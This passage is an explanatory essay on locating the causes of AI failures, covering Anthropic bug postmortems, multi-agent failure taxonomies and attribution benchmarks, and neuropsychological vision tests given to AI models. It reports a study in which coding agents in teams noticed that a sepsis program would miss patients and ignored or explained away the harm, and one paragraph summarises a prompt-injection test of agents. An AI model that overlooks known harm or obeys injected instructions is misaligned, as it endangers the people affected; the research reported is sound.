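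All this requires access to the model's internal activations, which most users of commercial AI systems don't have. They are closer to a clinician who has a patient's drawings but no brain scan. They can reword a question, repeat it or sometimes change the temperature, but they can't switch off a feature to see whether it caused the error.

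## Do error categories locate the fault in deployed AI products and agent systems?

A deployed AI product contains much more than a model. A router sends each request to a server, a sampler turns the model's probabilities into tokens, and a harness, the software around the model, supplies its prompts, memory and tools. Some products divide the work among several agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks and can use tools. Engineers can usually change one of these parts without touching the others, and they keep records of when each changed. It is therefore much safer to assume that components are separable here than for neurons, so error types might be a better guide to the fault.

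Two of Anthropic's own investigations allow a check, because in both cases its engineers eventually found the causes.

### Three bugs in one month

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three bugs that made its Claude models' answers worse in August and early September 2025. One, a routing bug, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for texts of up to a million tokens. Users received worse answers, but Anthropic mentions no particular type of error in them.

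A wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, caused an output-corruption bug. The bug sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

The sampler had a bug in the fast, approximate method it used to find the most probable tokens. The approximation should only have caused mistakes among the least probable of these, but it sometimes dropped the most probable token of all. Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 90 percent as the capital of Australia, Sydney 6 percent and other tokens 4 percent. If the sampler drops Canberra and scales up the rest, it will pick Sydney 60 percent of the time. The user would then see a false statement, even though the model had given the right answer by far the highest probability.

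| Bug | Symptom | Other clues to the location |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Generally worse answers | Only Sonnet 4 was affected, and the same users had trouble repeatedly |
| Output corruption | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | The same models worked normally on other companies' platforms |
| Sampler | Wrong choice of token, often not repeatable | The error depended on the model's configuration and on how many requests the server processed together |

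The stray characters were the most informative symptom. A model that lacks a fact will usually give a wrong answer in the right language, so a Thai word in an English answer suggests a fault in producing tokens. Such a word resembles the nonwords in Dell's naming model, which only one step could produce. But the sampler bug also affected how tokens were produced, so the stray characters could narrow the search but not identify the fault. Syntax errors were weaker evidence, because models also make them when nothing is broken. Anthropic doesn't report whether the characters led its engineers to the faulty setting, but it has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

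The routing bug produced no distinctive type of error, but its errors were unevenly distributed across users. Once the router sent a request to the wrong server, it tended to send the follow-up requests there too. One person could therefore get poor answers throughout a conversation while another noticed nothing. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

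Together, the bugs produced a mixture of complaints that matched no single bug. Anthropic writes that it looked like random, inconsistent degradation. Pooling the complaints hid the differences between them, as can happen when patients with different lesions are pooled.

The timing was also misleading. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests over servers. The change sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the affected share of Sonnet 4 requests rose from 0.8 percent at first to 16 percent in the worst hour. But the routing bug was already 24 days old, so an investigator who looked only for a new fault on 29 August would have missed it.

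Anthropic's tests didn't show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An earlier workaround had also hidden the sampler bug. Engineers added it in December 2024 after noticing that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at a temperature of zero. They later traced the problem to calculations that used different levels of numerical precision. In August 2025 they corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which exposed the fault in the approximate method. The missing token therefore had two causes, and finding one made it easy to overlook the other.

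Engineers identified the causes more reliably by running comparisons and undoing changes than by examining symptoms. For the sampler bug, they wrote a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on TPUs. They undid the change for Claude Haiku 3.5, where they had confirmed the bug, and later for Claude Opus 3, where users' complaints were consistent with it. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution, so nobody knew, even after the investigation, whether the sampler had caused any of that model's errors.

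### Forgetful and repetitive

The second case is closer to the Benton test, because users noticed something like perseveration. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), the company traced a month of complaints to three changes:

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
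| Faulty clearing of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | It seemed forgetful and repetitive, and made odd choices of tools |
| New instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | The quality of its code fell |

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can use it to decide what to do next. To make sessions cheaper to resume, engineers wanted to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the harness cleared it again at every later turn and kept only the most recent block. The model went on editing files and using tools with less and less information about why it had started.

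The complaint of forgetfulness was accurate, but it wasn't enough to locate the fault. If the model can't see why it made an edit, it may well make the edit again, so one missing record explains both the forgetting and the repetition. But the same complaints could also result from a conversation too long for the model to use reliably, a less capable model, or a repetition loop that arose inside the model.

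Comparing products narrowed the search more. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that its API, through which developers use the models directly, was unaffected. Since the same models worked normally there, the fault was probably in the software and settings around the model rather than in damaged weights. This inference didn't depend on the type of error users had reported.

Users had also complained that they were reaching their usage limits unusually fast. Anthropic stores the processed form of a conversation so that it doesn't have to reprocess the same text at every turn. Removing reasoning changed the text, so it no longer matched the stored version and the system had to reprocess it. Anthropic believes this explains the complaints. They were useful evidence because they came from outside the model's answers, but they were not conclusive, since an agent that repeats its work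 also uses more tokens. More frequent failures to match the stored version would have been more specific evidence.

With this bug, a session left idle for more than an hour should go wrong, but one of the same length without a break should not. Users' complaints could not show this difference, but an engineer who suspected the clearing of old reasoning could check for it by comparing two such sessions.

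Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause of the bug. Two unrelated experiments made this harder. One of them, a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers did not see it even when they tested the public version.

The changes overlapped, which made the complaints harder to interpret. For 12 days, some users had both the lower reasoning setting and the faulty clearing. The instruction to write less came six days after the fix for the clearing bug, so users may have thought the same decline was continuing. Engineers found the effect of this instruction by removing lines from the prompt one at a time, an ablation of the prompt rather than the network. On one test, the instruction lowered the scores of both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3 percent.

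The engineers had deliberately lowered the reasoning setting because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. They changed it back when users said they preferred better answers.

These two cases can't show how often a given complaint points to a given part. Both are a company's own accounts of faults it managed to explain, and neither includes how often similar complaints had other causes. Estimating a likelihood ratio for the complaint "forgetful and repetitive" would require many such investigations, including some in which the harness was working.

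### Symptoms and causes in a failure taxonomy

Researchers who study multi-agent systems do have many failed runs to compare. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used them to build MAST, the best-known failure taxonomy (a fixed list of failure types with rules for assigning cases to them). The seven systems they studied failed on between 41 and 86.7 percent of their tasks. MAST has 14 failure types in three categories. System design issues made up about 44 percent of the recorded failures, misalignment between agents 32 percent, and problems with checking the work 24 percent.

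People can apply the list consistently. Expert annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, and agreement was 0.79 on systems and tasks outside the original set. Agreement between the experts and a language model that assigned the labels was 0.77. These figures are about as good as those for scorers of the Benton test, but they measure only whether annotators choose the same label, and two annotators who agree on a cause can both be wrong.

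That matters because some of MAST's labels describe what an annotator can see, while others already contain an explanation:

| Failure type | Category in MAST | Share of failures | Kind of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a step | System design | 15.7% | Symptom |
| Acting against one's own stated reasoning | Between agents | 13.2% | Symptom |
| Checking the work incorrectly | Checking | 9.1% | Faulty stage |
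| Losing the conversation history | System design | 2.8% | Cause |
| Withholding information | Between agents | 0.85% | Cause |

An annotator can see a repeated step in the log, but putting it under "system design" assumes that the design caused it. A loop inside the model could look the same in the log. An annotator using MAST on a run with the Claude Code bug might label it "repeating a step" before the investigation and "losing the conversation history" after it, because they would know more about the same run.

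Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that similar behaviour can have different root causes. They note, for example, that when information is missing, one agent may have withheld it, another may have ignored it, or the system may have managed its memory badly. To tell these causes apart, an annotator needs to see what each agent received.

Some failures also fit several labels or none. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared three of its failed forecasts with MAST. Two had a clear match, but the third, in which the agents had drifted towards a compromise between their estimates, did not. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each run because causes often interact.

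Automatic labelling makes such lists easier to use on a large scale, but not more valid. *SynthDCB* (2026), a test of agents that operate devices, used a language model to assign 27,252 failed attempts to twelve "failure mechanisms", based on the instructions, the record of each attempt and the test results. When a second model reviewed the 399 cases under one of the labels, it kept that label in only 212.

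Interpreting a label also requires checking how often it appears in successful runs. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that MAST's checking failures often occur in successful runs too. If a type of failure is about as common in successful runs as in failed ones, finding it in a failed run does little to explain why that run failed.

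Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a similar problem in a safety test in which harmful instructions reach an agent by various routes. In 84.9 percent of the successful attacks, the instruction had arrived in a response from an outside service. This high figure reflected the design of the test, because 84.6 percent of the tasks the researchers could classify delivered the instruction in this way. It is not evidence that agents are especially bad at handling such responses. After the researchers adjusted for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for local files, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02.

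Cemri and colleagues tested some causes by changing a system. In ChatDev, whose agents write software together, clearer roles raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and an added check of the overall goal raised it by 15.6 points. These results support the view that design contributes to failure, but they don't show that any particular failed run had the fault that the change addressed.

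### Naming the agent and the step

Other researchers try to identify the source of a failure directly, without classifying the failure by type, a task called failure attribution. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems into a benchmark called Who&When. Annotators marked the decisive error in each run, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. This definition concerns a cause rather than a symptom, but the annotators had to imagine the corrected run, and they were uncertain about some cases.

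One run from the benchmark shows why the visible error can be misleading. The task was to count the films that appeared in two top-ten rankings. A web-search agent retrieved the right table at step 12. At step 16 another agent compared the rankings but left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in one of them, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. The decisive error was the omission made while reading the table, but a user who sees only the wrong number might suspect the arithmetic or the search.

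In 2025, the best method Zhang and colleagues tested identified the agent at fault in 53.5 percent of runs, but the exact step in only 14.2 percent. Some methods were worse than random guessing at finding the step. The predictions were more reliable in aggregate than for individual runs. The same was true of Roll and colleagues' error profiles for damaged language models.

Newer methods do much better. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), a language model turned each log into a map of which earlier results each step used. A second model then worked backwards from the visible error. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also traced how errors spread from step to step. For each method, the table gives the results for the model that found the exact step most often.

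| Method | Test | Right agent | Exact step | Right type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, automatically designed systems | 71.2% | 55.2% | – |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, hand-designed systems | 63.8% | 29.3% | – |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all systems | 72.3% | 52.7% | – |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | 85.4% | 80.3% | 41.0% |

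Combined, the two sets of results from Bakish and colleagues come to about 47 percent for the exact step, so DeFA is somewhat ahead on the full benchmark. Neither method is reliable enough to assign blame in a single run without further checks.

The last row bears most directly on the value of error types. DeFA found the faulty step about twice as often as it named the type of error. With two other models, it found the step 76 and 78 percent of the time and named the type 34 and 38 percent of the time. The method traces how information moved through the run, chooses a step, and only then classifies what went wrong there. For these systems, the location is apparently easier to find than the category, but diagnosis by error type requires the reverse.

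The arrangement of the log also affects whether a model finds the faulty step. Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without adding any information, and the share of faulty steps that DeepSeek-V3.2 located exactly rose from 20 to 45 percent. In one of their examples, a model blamed the step where the error became visible when it read the raw log, but the step where the error began when it read the rearranged log.

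### Injected errors and natural ones

The higher scores on Who&When Pro are partly due to the artificial way its failures were produced. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, which its creators made by repeating the first part of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs in which the error turned success into failure, and labelled each with one of 18 error types, from perception to coordination. The location of the error is therefore known in advance, as it is with deliberate lesions in a language model.

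But an injected error may look different from a natural one. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that scored the wording of each step without comparing it with the rest of the run. In one of the benchmark's systems, the classifier found the faulty step in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found only 59 percent. In another system, the classifier found 95 percent of the faulty steps from the agents' written reasoning.

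The classifier must have picked up traces of the injection, since it had no way to check a step against earlier ones. On a different benchmark of injected and natural failures, a similar classifier found 66 percent of the injected errors but only 20 percent of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48 percent of the injected errors and 55 percent of the natural ones. Both scored 50.3 percent overall, but only because of how many failures of each kind the benchmark contained.

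DeFA's results do not necessarily come from such traces. Xu and Gao found that models without special training mostly did not rely on one of the clearest cues, the point where an agent's written reasoning stops. When Xu and Gao extended the reasoning past the error, these models lost at most 9 points of accuracy, while models trained on the benchmark's labels lost between 31 and 99. Still, a score on injected errors may not reliably predict success with natural failures.

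Natural failures often have more than one error, so it may be unclear which was decisive. In TRAIL, a benchmark described in *CatchBench* (2026), annotators found 841 errors in 148 runs, or nearly six per run. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark faulty steps in 289 runs, and the experts disagreed in up to about 60 percent of cases. One expert might fault an agent for writing code before searching the web, for instance, while another accepts either order. Some attributions counted as wrong on other benchmarks may therefore be reasonable answers that the annotators didn't choose.

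The fault may also lie outside the agent. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed runs because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking the test and its software environment first, since a broken dependency or a badly written task can make a correct action look wrong. It also recommends running the same agent in a different environment to see whether it still fails, and recording a case as unresolved when the evidence fits several causes.

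### Running the failed case again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that an engineer cannot tell from a finished log whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They say the engineer should instead restore the system to an earlier point, change only the suspected cause and let the run continue. *DoVer* (2025) treats each attribution as a hypothesis and tests it this way. For the Claude Code bug, the same test would be to put the missing reasoning back into a session that had gone wrong and see whether the repetition stopped.

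Restoring a run exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored five copies of each state with the same random seed and continued each copy with the same fixed actions. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time.

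The saved states did not include the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, the restored runs matched the original in every state. Without it, an engineer who changed a suspected cause might have mistaken a difference caused by the random numbers for an effect of the change. Comparing the restored runs only with each other would not have revealed the problem, so the engineer also needs to check that an unchanged restored run matches the original.

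### When no agent is at fault

Some failures of agent teams have no single source to restore or correct. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine, all running the same Claude model. In the team, a project manager divided a programming task into eight modules, and eight coders each wrote one.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. With 28 sepsis cases among 100 test patients, the program had to treat at least 27 people, so even with no false alarms the average cost would be $1,445. The agents could not meet both goals and had to decide which to give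 up.

Teams were less safe than single agents, catching a smaller share of sepsis cases with all five models. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model. It was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of why people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. The coders tended to stay within their own modules and were less likely to run the complete program. When they noticed that it would miss patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else.

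To test this explanation, Srinivasan and colleagues estimated how much better each arrangement did than the ordinary team. They then repeated the estimate after accounting for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. If these behaviours explain the gap, accounting for them should shrink it.

| Arrangement | Advantage over the ordinary team, in points | Advantage after accounting for the three behaviours | Share explained |
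|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Team with both a safety lead and a specification | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any file. The specification seems to have worked by making the agents more cautious within their own modules.

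The shrinking differences are not proof by themselves. Another language model identified the three behaviours from the logs and had access to how each run ended, although its instructions required a quotation for every behaviour it recorded. Something else might also have made some runs both more careful and safer. The results with a safety lead are stronger evidence, because both the behaviour and the outcome changed when the researchers changed who was responsible.

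The explanation worked less well for a second task, in which the agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Opus 4.7 was the only model for which testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap. The study covered only Claude models, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

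Who&When's definition of a decisive error would be hard to apply to the sepsis teams because several different steps might each have prevented the failure. The manager could have assigned a final safety check, or any of the eight coders could have run the complete program and corrected it. The failure could also have occurred even if every agent completed the work it was given. Testing the model alone would not reveal the problem either, since the single agent ran on the same weights and caught more cases.

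Adding reviewer agents did not reliably help, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable repair combined the safety lead with the written specification, which brought the sepsis teams back into the single agent's range. The engineers didn't need to replace or retrain any agent, because the original team's problem was a job that nobody had assigned.

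## How could an AI failure analysis follow the Benton test's method?

People found the causes of errors in agent teams and in Anthropic's products mostly by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the errors changed. The Benton test allows similar comparisons because a psychologist can give it in several ways. An analyst of AI failures could borrow this method without the hints about brain regions.

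### The procedure

The method has seven steps, each of which guards against a different mistake:

1. Define each error type by its visible form. "The clause is missing from the summary" describes an output, whereas "the model forgot the clause" already contains a diagnosis, as some of MAST's labels do.
2. Write scoring rules, and have two people score the same outputs independently. If they often disagree about a type, as Benton scorers do about some size errors, its rate may depend on who did the scoring.
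3. Score every error in every output, including outputs that seem acceptable. Otherwise the profile will mostly contain failures that someone happened to notice.
4. Compare the profile with norms. An error that is just as common when the system works normally is not a sign of a new fault.
5. Vary the task but keep the material the same. If an error persists when the task no longer needs a particular stage, that stage is probably not the main cause.
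6. Treat the result as a hypothesis and list its rivals. A sign can be much more common with a fault than without it and still usually have another cause, as in the example with Bayes' rule.
7. Change the suspected part and run new cases. This helps to separate a cause from something that merely accompanies the error.

The analyst should also repeat the test, because a profile from one session may not be stable. *A randomised controlled intervention trial evaluating the efficacy of a Mediterranean dietary pattern* (2015) cites retest correlations for the Benton test of .78 for the number correct and .57 for the number of errors, where 1 means that the first session perfectly predicts the second. The rate of a single error type is probably even less stable than the total, because it depends on fewer mistakes.

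### Comparing administrations

The fifth step is needed because one task can't separate abilities that it always uses together. Drawing a Benton design from memory requires seeing it, remembering it and controlling the pencil. Copying the design removes the need to remember it, and a multiple-choice version removes the need to draw. This step is easy to overlook because a profile of error types already looks like a finding.

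| Drawing from memory | Copying | Multiple choice | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Good | Poor | Memory |
| Poor | Good | Good | Recalling the design without a cue |
| Poor | Poor | Good | Drawing |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | Perception, or several problems at once |

A score counts as poor only relative to the norms for that administration. Nearly everyone finds copying easier than recall, and someone who guesses will get about a quarter of the multiple-choice items right.

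The order of the tasks matters too. In *Visual memory profile in 22q11.2 microdeletion syndrome*, participants drew the designs from memory before they copied them. Copying first would have given them practice for the memory test. An analyst testing a model can avoid this problem by starting each task in a new conversation.

A difference between two scores is often less reliable than either score. If two versions have the same spread and the same reliability *r*, and their scores have a correlation of *c*, the reliability of the difference is

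(*r* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

With a reliability of .78 and an invented correlation of .60, the reliability of the difference between the two scores is only .45. The real correlation between the drawing and multiple-choice versions may well be high. Moses (1986), in *Factor structure of Benton's tests of visual retention*, found that the two versions performed very similarly in a factor analysis of 97 psychiatric patients, neurological patients and controls. A clinician should therefore be careful with a small gap between them. Someone analysing an AI can make both scores more reliable by running hundreds of items in each version.

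Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used this kind of comparison in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* to study why language models get facts wrong. They built a test from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia, with ten questions for each. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, stopping just before the answer, and had the model supply it. To check recall, they asked about the fact without the passage, in both directions. For example, a model might be able to name the club where the band Oasis played its first concert but be unable to name the band when given the club. Multiple-choice questions tested recognition.

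GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but they could not recall 25 to 33 percent without reasoning first. Models also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, except when they could choose from a list. This suggests that they had stored the facts but had trouble retrieving them.

However, part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the scoring. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if the model answered all four ordinary questions correctly. If a model had an independent 90 percent chance of success on each test or question, it would pass at least one of the two tests 99 percent of the time and answer all four questions correctly 66 percent of the time. Answers about the same fact are not independent, so the real effect is probably smaller. The comparison between direct and reverse questions doesn't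 have this problem.

### A missing clause in 200 contracts

All the numbers in this example are invented. A language model summarises 200 contracts, and 40 of the summaries leave out a clause that limits the supplier's liability. Two people check the summaries independently and agree on all 40 omissions. A month earlier, the same system left out such clauses in only 10 of 200 summaries of similar contracts, so something may have changed.

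The analyst gives the model two more tasks with the 40 contracts. The first corresponds to the Benton test's copying task: the clause is right beside the request for a summary, so the model doesn't have to search for it. In the second, the model reads the whole contract and, instead of writing a summary, chooses among the real clause, two altered versions and "the contract has no such clause".

| Result for the 40 contracts | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
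|---|---|---|
| Omissions with the clause beside the request | 38 | 4 |
| Failures to recognise the clause in multiple choice | 6 | 36 |
| Likely problem | How the model writes the summary | Finding the clause in a long text |

In scenario 1, the model can usually find the clause but leaves it out of the summary even when the clause is right beside the request. In scenario 2, the model usually includes the clause when it doesn't have to find it first.

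Scenario 2 had 36 failures, more than the 30 that guessing would produce. The excess makes sense if the model usually chose "the contract has no such clause", as it should if it never found the clause. If it mostly chose the altered versions, the options may have been misleading. The analyst should also include some contracts that lack the clause, to check whether the model gives the "no such clause" answer whether or not the clause is there.

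The analyst also needs to repeat the original task. These 40 contracts were selected because the model had failed on them once, and if its omissions are partly random, some will disappear on any second attempt. If a plain repeat produced 39 omissions, the drop to 4 in scenario 2 would be strong evidence that the clause's position matters. If it produced only 8, most of the improvement would have happened anyway.

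Several other explanations could produce the same numbers, or narrow the diagnosis further:

| Scenario | Possible explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A length limit leaves no room for the clause | Allow a longer summary |
| 1 | The model treats the clause as unimportant | Ask for all limits on liability |
| 1 | The wording of the options gives away the answer | Ask the multiple-choice questions without the contract |
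| 1 | Other software deletes the clause afterwards | Read the model's unedited output |
| 2 | The harness cuts long contracts short | Check the exact text that reached the model |
| 2 | The model overlooks clauses in the middle | Move the clause to the beginning |
| 2 | Putting the clause beside the request marks it as important | Put a trivial clause there and see whether the model includes it |

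The same repairs should also have different effects under the two diagnoses. A list of topics that every summary must cover should help in scenario 1, but less in scenario 2 if the model still can't find the clause. Giving the model one section of the contract at a time should help in scenario 2 and make little difference in scenario 1. The analyst should try both repairs on new contracts, because the original 40 have already shaped the hypothesis.

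### Clinical vision tests for AI models

Researchers have already given a set of neuropsychological tests to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In these models, a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a projection layer converts these into a form that a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer.

In a 2025 study, Gene Tangtartharakul and Katherine Storrs of the University of Auckland gave 51 visual tests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Twenty-nine tests came from clinical batteries and 22 from a collection based on experimental psychology. The tasks included comparing line lengths, matching abstract shapes, naming overlapping letters and recognising objects from silhouettes. The researchers left out two tests that required drawing.

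The researchers used published scores from healthy adults for 24 of the tests and collected scores online from 60 adults for the other 27. Following clinical practice, they counted a score as a deficit if it was more than two standard deviations below the healthy average. GPT-4o and Claude had deficits on 18 of the 50 tests where this could be calculated, and Gemini had deficits on 16. If healthy people's scores follow a bell curve, a typical person would score that low on about one test in 50.

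The researchers divided the tests into low-level tests of simple features such as length and orientation, mid-level tests of grouping parts into shapes, and high-level tests of recognising objects. The models did slightly better than people on the high-level tests but much worse on the others. For example, they named letters and shapes as well as people did, but their accuracy fell considerably when these overlapped. Tangtartharakul and Storrs concluded that an artificial system can recognise complex objects without developing visual skills that people find basic.

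According to the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), a person with these results would probably be diagnosed with visual form agnosia, a difficulty in interpreting shapes that can follow damage to the visual cortex. But people with this condition usually have trouble recognising objects too, and Storrs calls the models' pattern incredibly rare in humans. One explanation Storrs offers is that captions in the training data often name objects but seldom describe the exact size, shape and position of lines. If so, the models would have gaps in their training rather than a damaged part.

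The deficits are better established than the division into levels. The researchers sorted the tests partly by asking 11 other vision scientists, and did not present the groups as exact. High-level tests involved naming a picture more often than the others did, so the models may have had trouble with tasks such as comparing two images, whatever the level of vision involved. Using the same images in several kinds of task would help separate these explanations.

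### Seen by the encoder, missing from the answer

Studies of open models suggest that an error on a simple visual task can arise after the vision encoder. In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), probes on the vision encoders of two small models solved two simple tasks, one with a pair of circles and one with crossing lines, with at least 99.47 percent accuracy. Vision-language models often fail such tasks. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports a similar result for judging how steeply a surface slants. The vision encoders of four models represented the slant well, and the difficulty seemed to arise at the interface between vision and language.

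*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with probes at three points: the vision encoder, the projection layer and the output of the language model. This resembles comparing different administrations of the Benton test, because each probe bypasses the later stages. If a probe succeeds on the encoder but fails on the projection layer, the information probably became harder to use between the two.

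The language model can also represent the right answer internally but then output a more familiar one. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used pictures in which the correct count differs from the usual one, as it would for a dog with five legs. When the smaller of two Qwen models gave the usual number, a probe had favoured the correct one at an intermediate layer in 49.8 percent of cases. For the larger model, the figure was 62.5 percent.

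Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often a model has the visual information it needs but fails to use it. They asked LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. If a model calls a red traffic light green, the answer alone can't show whether it failed to represent the colour or failed to use that information. Probes found the necessary information in 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's.

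Because a probe can be wrong, the researchers also calculated a lower limit. They added noise to the object in each picture, which made the probe miss the information more often. They then assumed that the probe would miss it at least that often when the information was really absent. If *m* is the share of errors in which the probe finds nothing, and *m*<sub>noise</sub> is that share after adding noise, the share with unused information is at least

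1 − *m*/*m*<sub>noise</sub>.

The lower limit was 77.5 percent for LLaVA and 61.0 percent for Qwen, so unused information would still explain most of the errors.

The researchers then tested the diagnosis by increasing the attention from the text to the part of the image containing the object. This corrected 25.2 percent of the errors in which the probe had found the information and 12 percent of the others. The difference supports the diagnosis on average, but the test can't confirm the cause of every error, because most errors in the first group remained and some in the second were corrected.

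### Newer models

The models in the Auckland study date from 2024, but some of their successors still fail simple visual tasks. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* tested models on comparing images, searching for a series of targets and following a continuous line. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 barely did better than chance on two variants of these tasks, which are trivial for people.

Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions in November 2026. A question could enter the benchmark only if three people independently answered it correctly, and if a model couldn't answer it from the text alone. A model received credit if any of three attempts was right. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, well above its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol:

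| Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37.2% | 65.6% |
| Tracing lines | 28.0% | 84.0% |
| Perceiving mirror images | 50.0% | 79.7% |
| Recognising the content of text | 16.8% | 45.3% |
| Counting | 10.7% | 27.5% |

Changing the model once tripled the score for tracing lines, so a list of typical weaknesses can quickly become outdated. Counting also improved, but GPT-6 Astra still failed nearly three-quarters of the counting questions on all three attempts.

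These scores don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use, because Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably. The images and scoring also differ from those in the Auckland study, so the results can't show how much the earlier deficits have shrunk.

Some wrong answers are more informative than the scores. One picture has the letters "cirto" in a speech bubble, and GPT-6 Astra read them as "Grito", the Spanish word for "shout", on all three attempts. Another has 106 rings of the same colour, and the model answered 56, 78 and 121. A wrong answer that stays the same may come from a strong expectation, whereas scattered answers suggest the model has no reliable way to count so many objects.

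Su and colleagues call the first error "prior substitution", which already includes an explanation. A better name under the first step of the procedure would be "expected word instead of the written one". They warn that their examples do not establish what causes such errors or how common they are. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites research that traces counting problems to the step that turns visual information into number words, but GPT-6 Astra's errors may have a different cause.

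### Human norms and populations of models

Whether a model has a deficit depends on the comparison group. *KidVis* (2026) uses the abilities of a six-year-old child as its baseline, and reports a score of 67.3 for GPT-5 and 95.3 for the human group. In HumanSightBench, the human score is perfect by design, because the benchmark excludes questions that the human checkers got wrong. Since the human scores don't vary, an analyst can't calculate how many standard deviations a model falls below them.

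Even with a suitable human group, the same score may mean different things for a person and a model. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should not interpret models' scores on human tests as human traits without first checking for measurement invariance. This requires that

*F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*),

where *F* is the probability distribution of the answers *X*, *ξ* is the ability that the test should measure, and *g* is the group. In other words, a person and a model with the same ability should have the same chance of giving each answer.

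The Auckland results are a reason to doubt that this holds for vision. A neurologist whose patient has severe trouble with simple shapes can expect the patient to have some trouble recognising objects too, but the same prediction would have been wrong for all three models.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that researchers usually validate human tests with methods such as factor analysis, which depend on meaningful differences between individuals. Such methods would be hard to apply to the three Auckland models, because their strengths and weaknesses were very similar, with correlations above .79 between their scores, and because three test-takers are too few.

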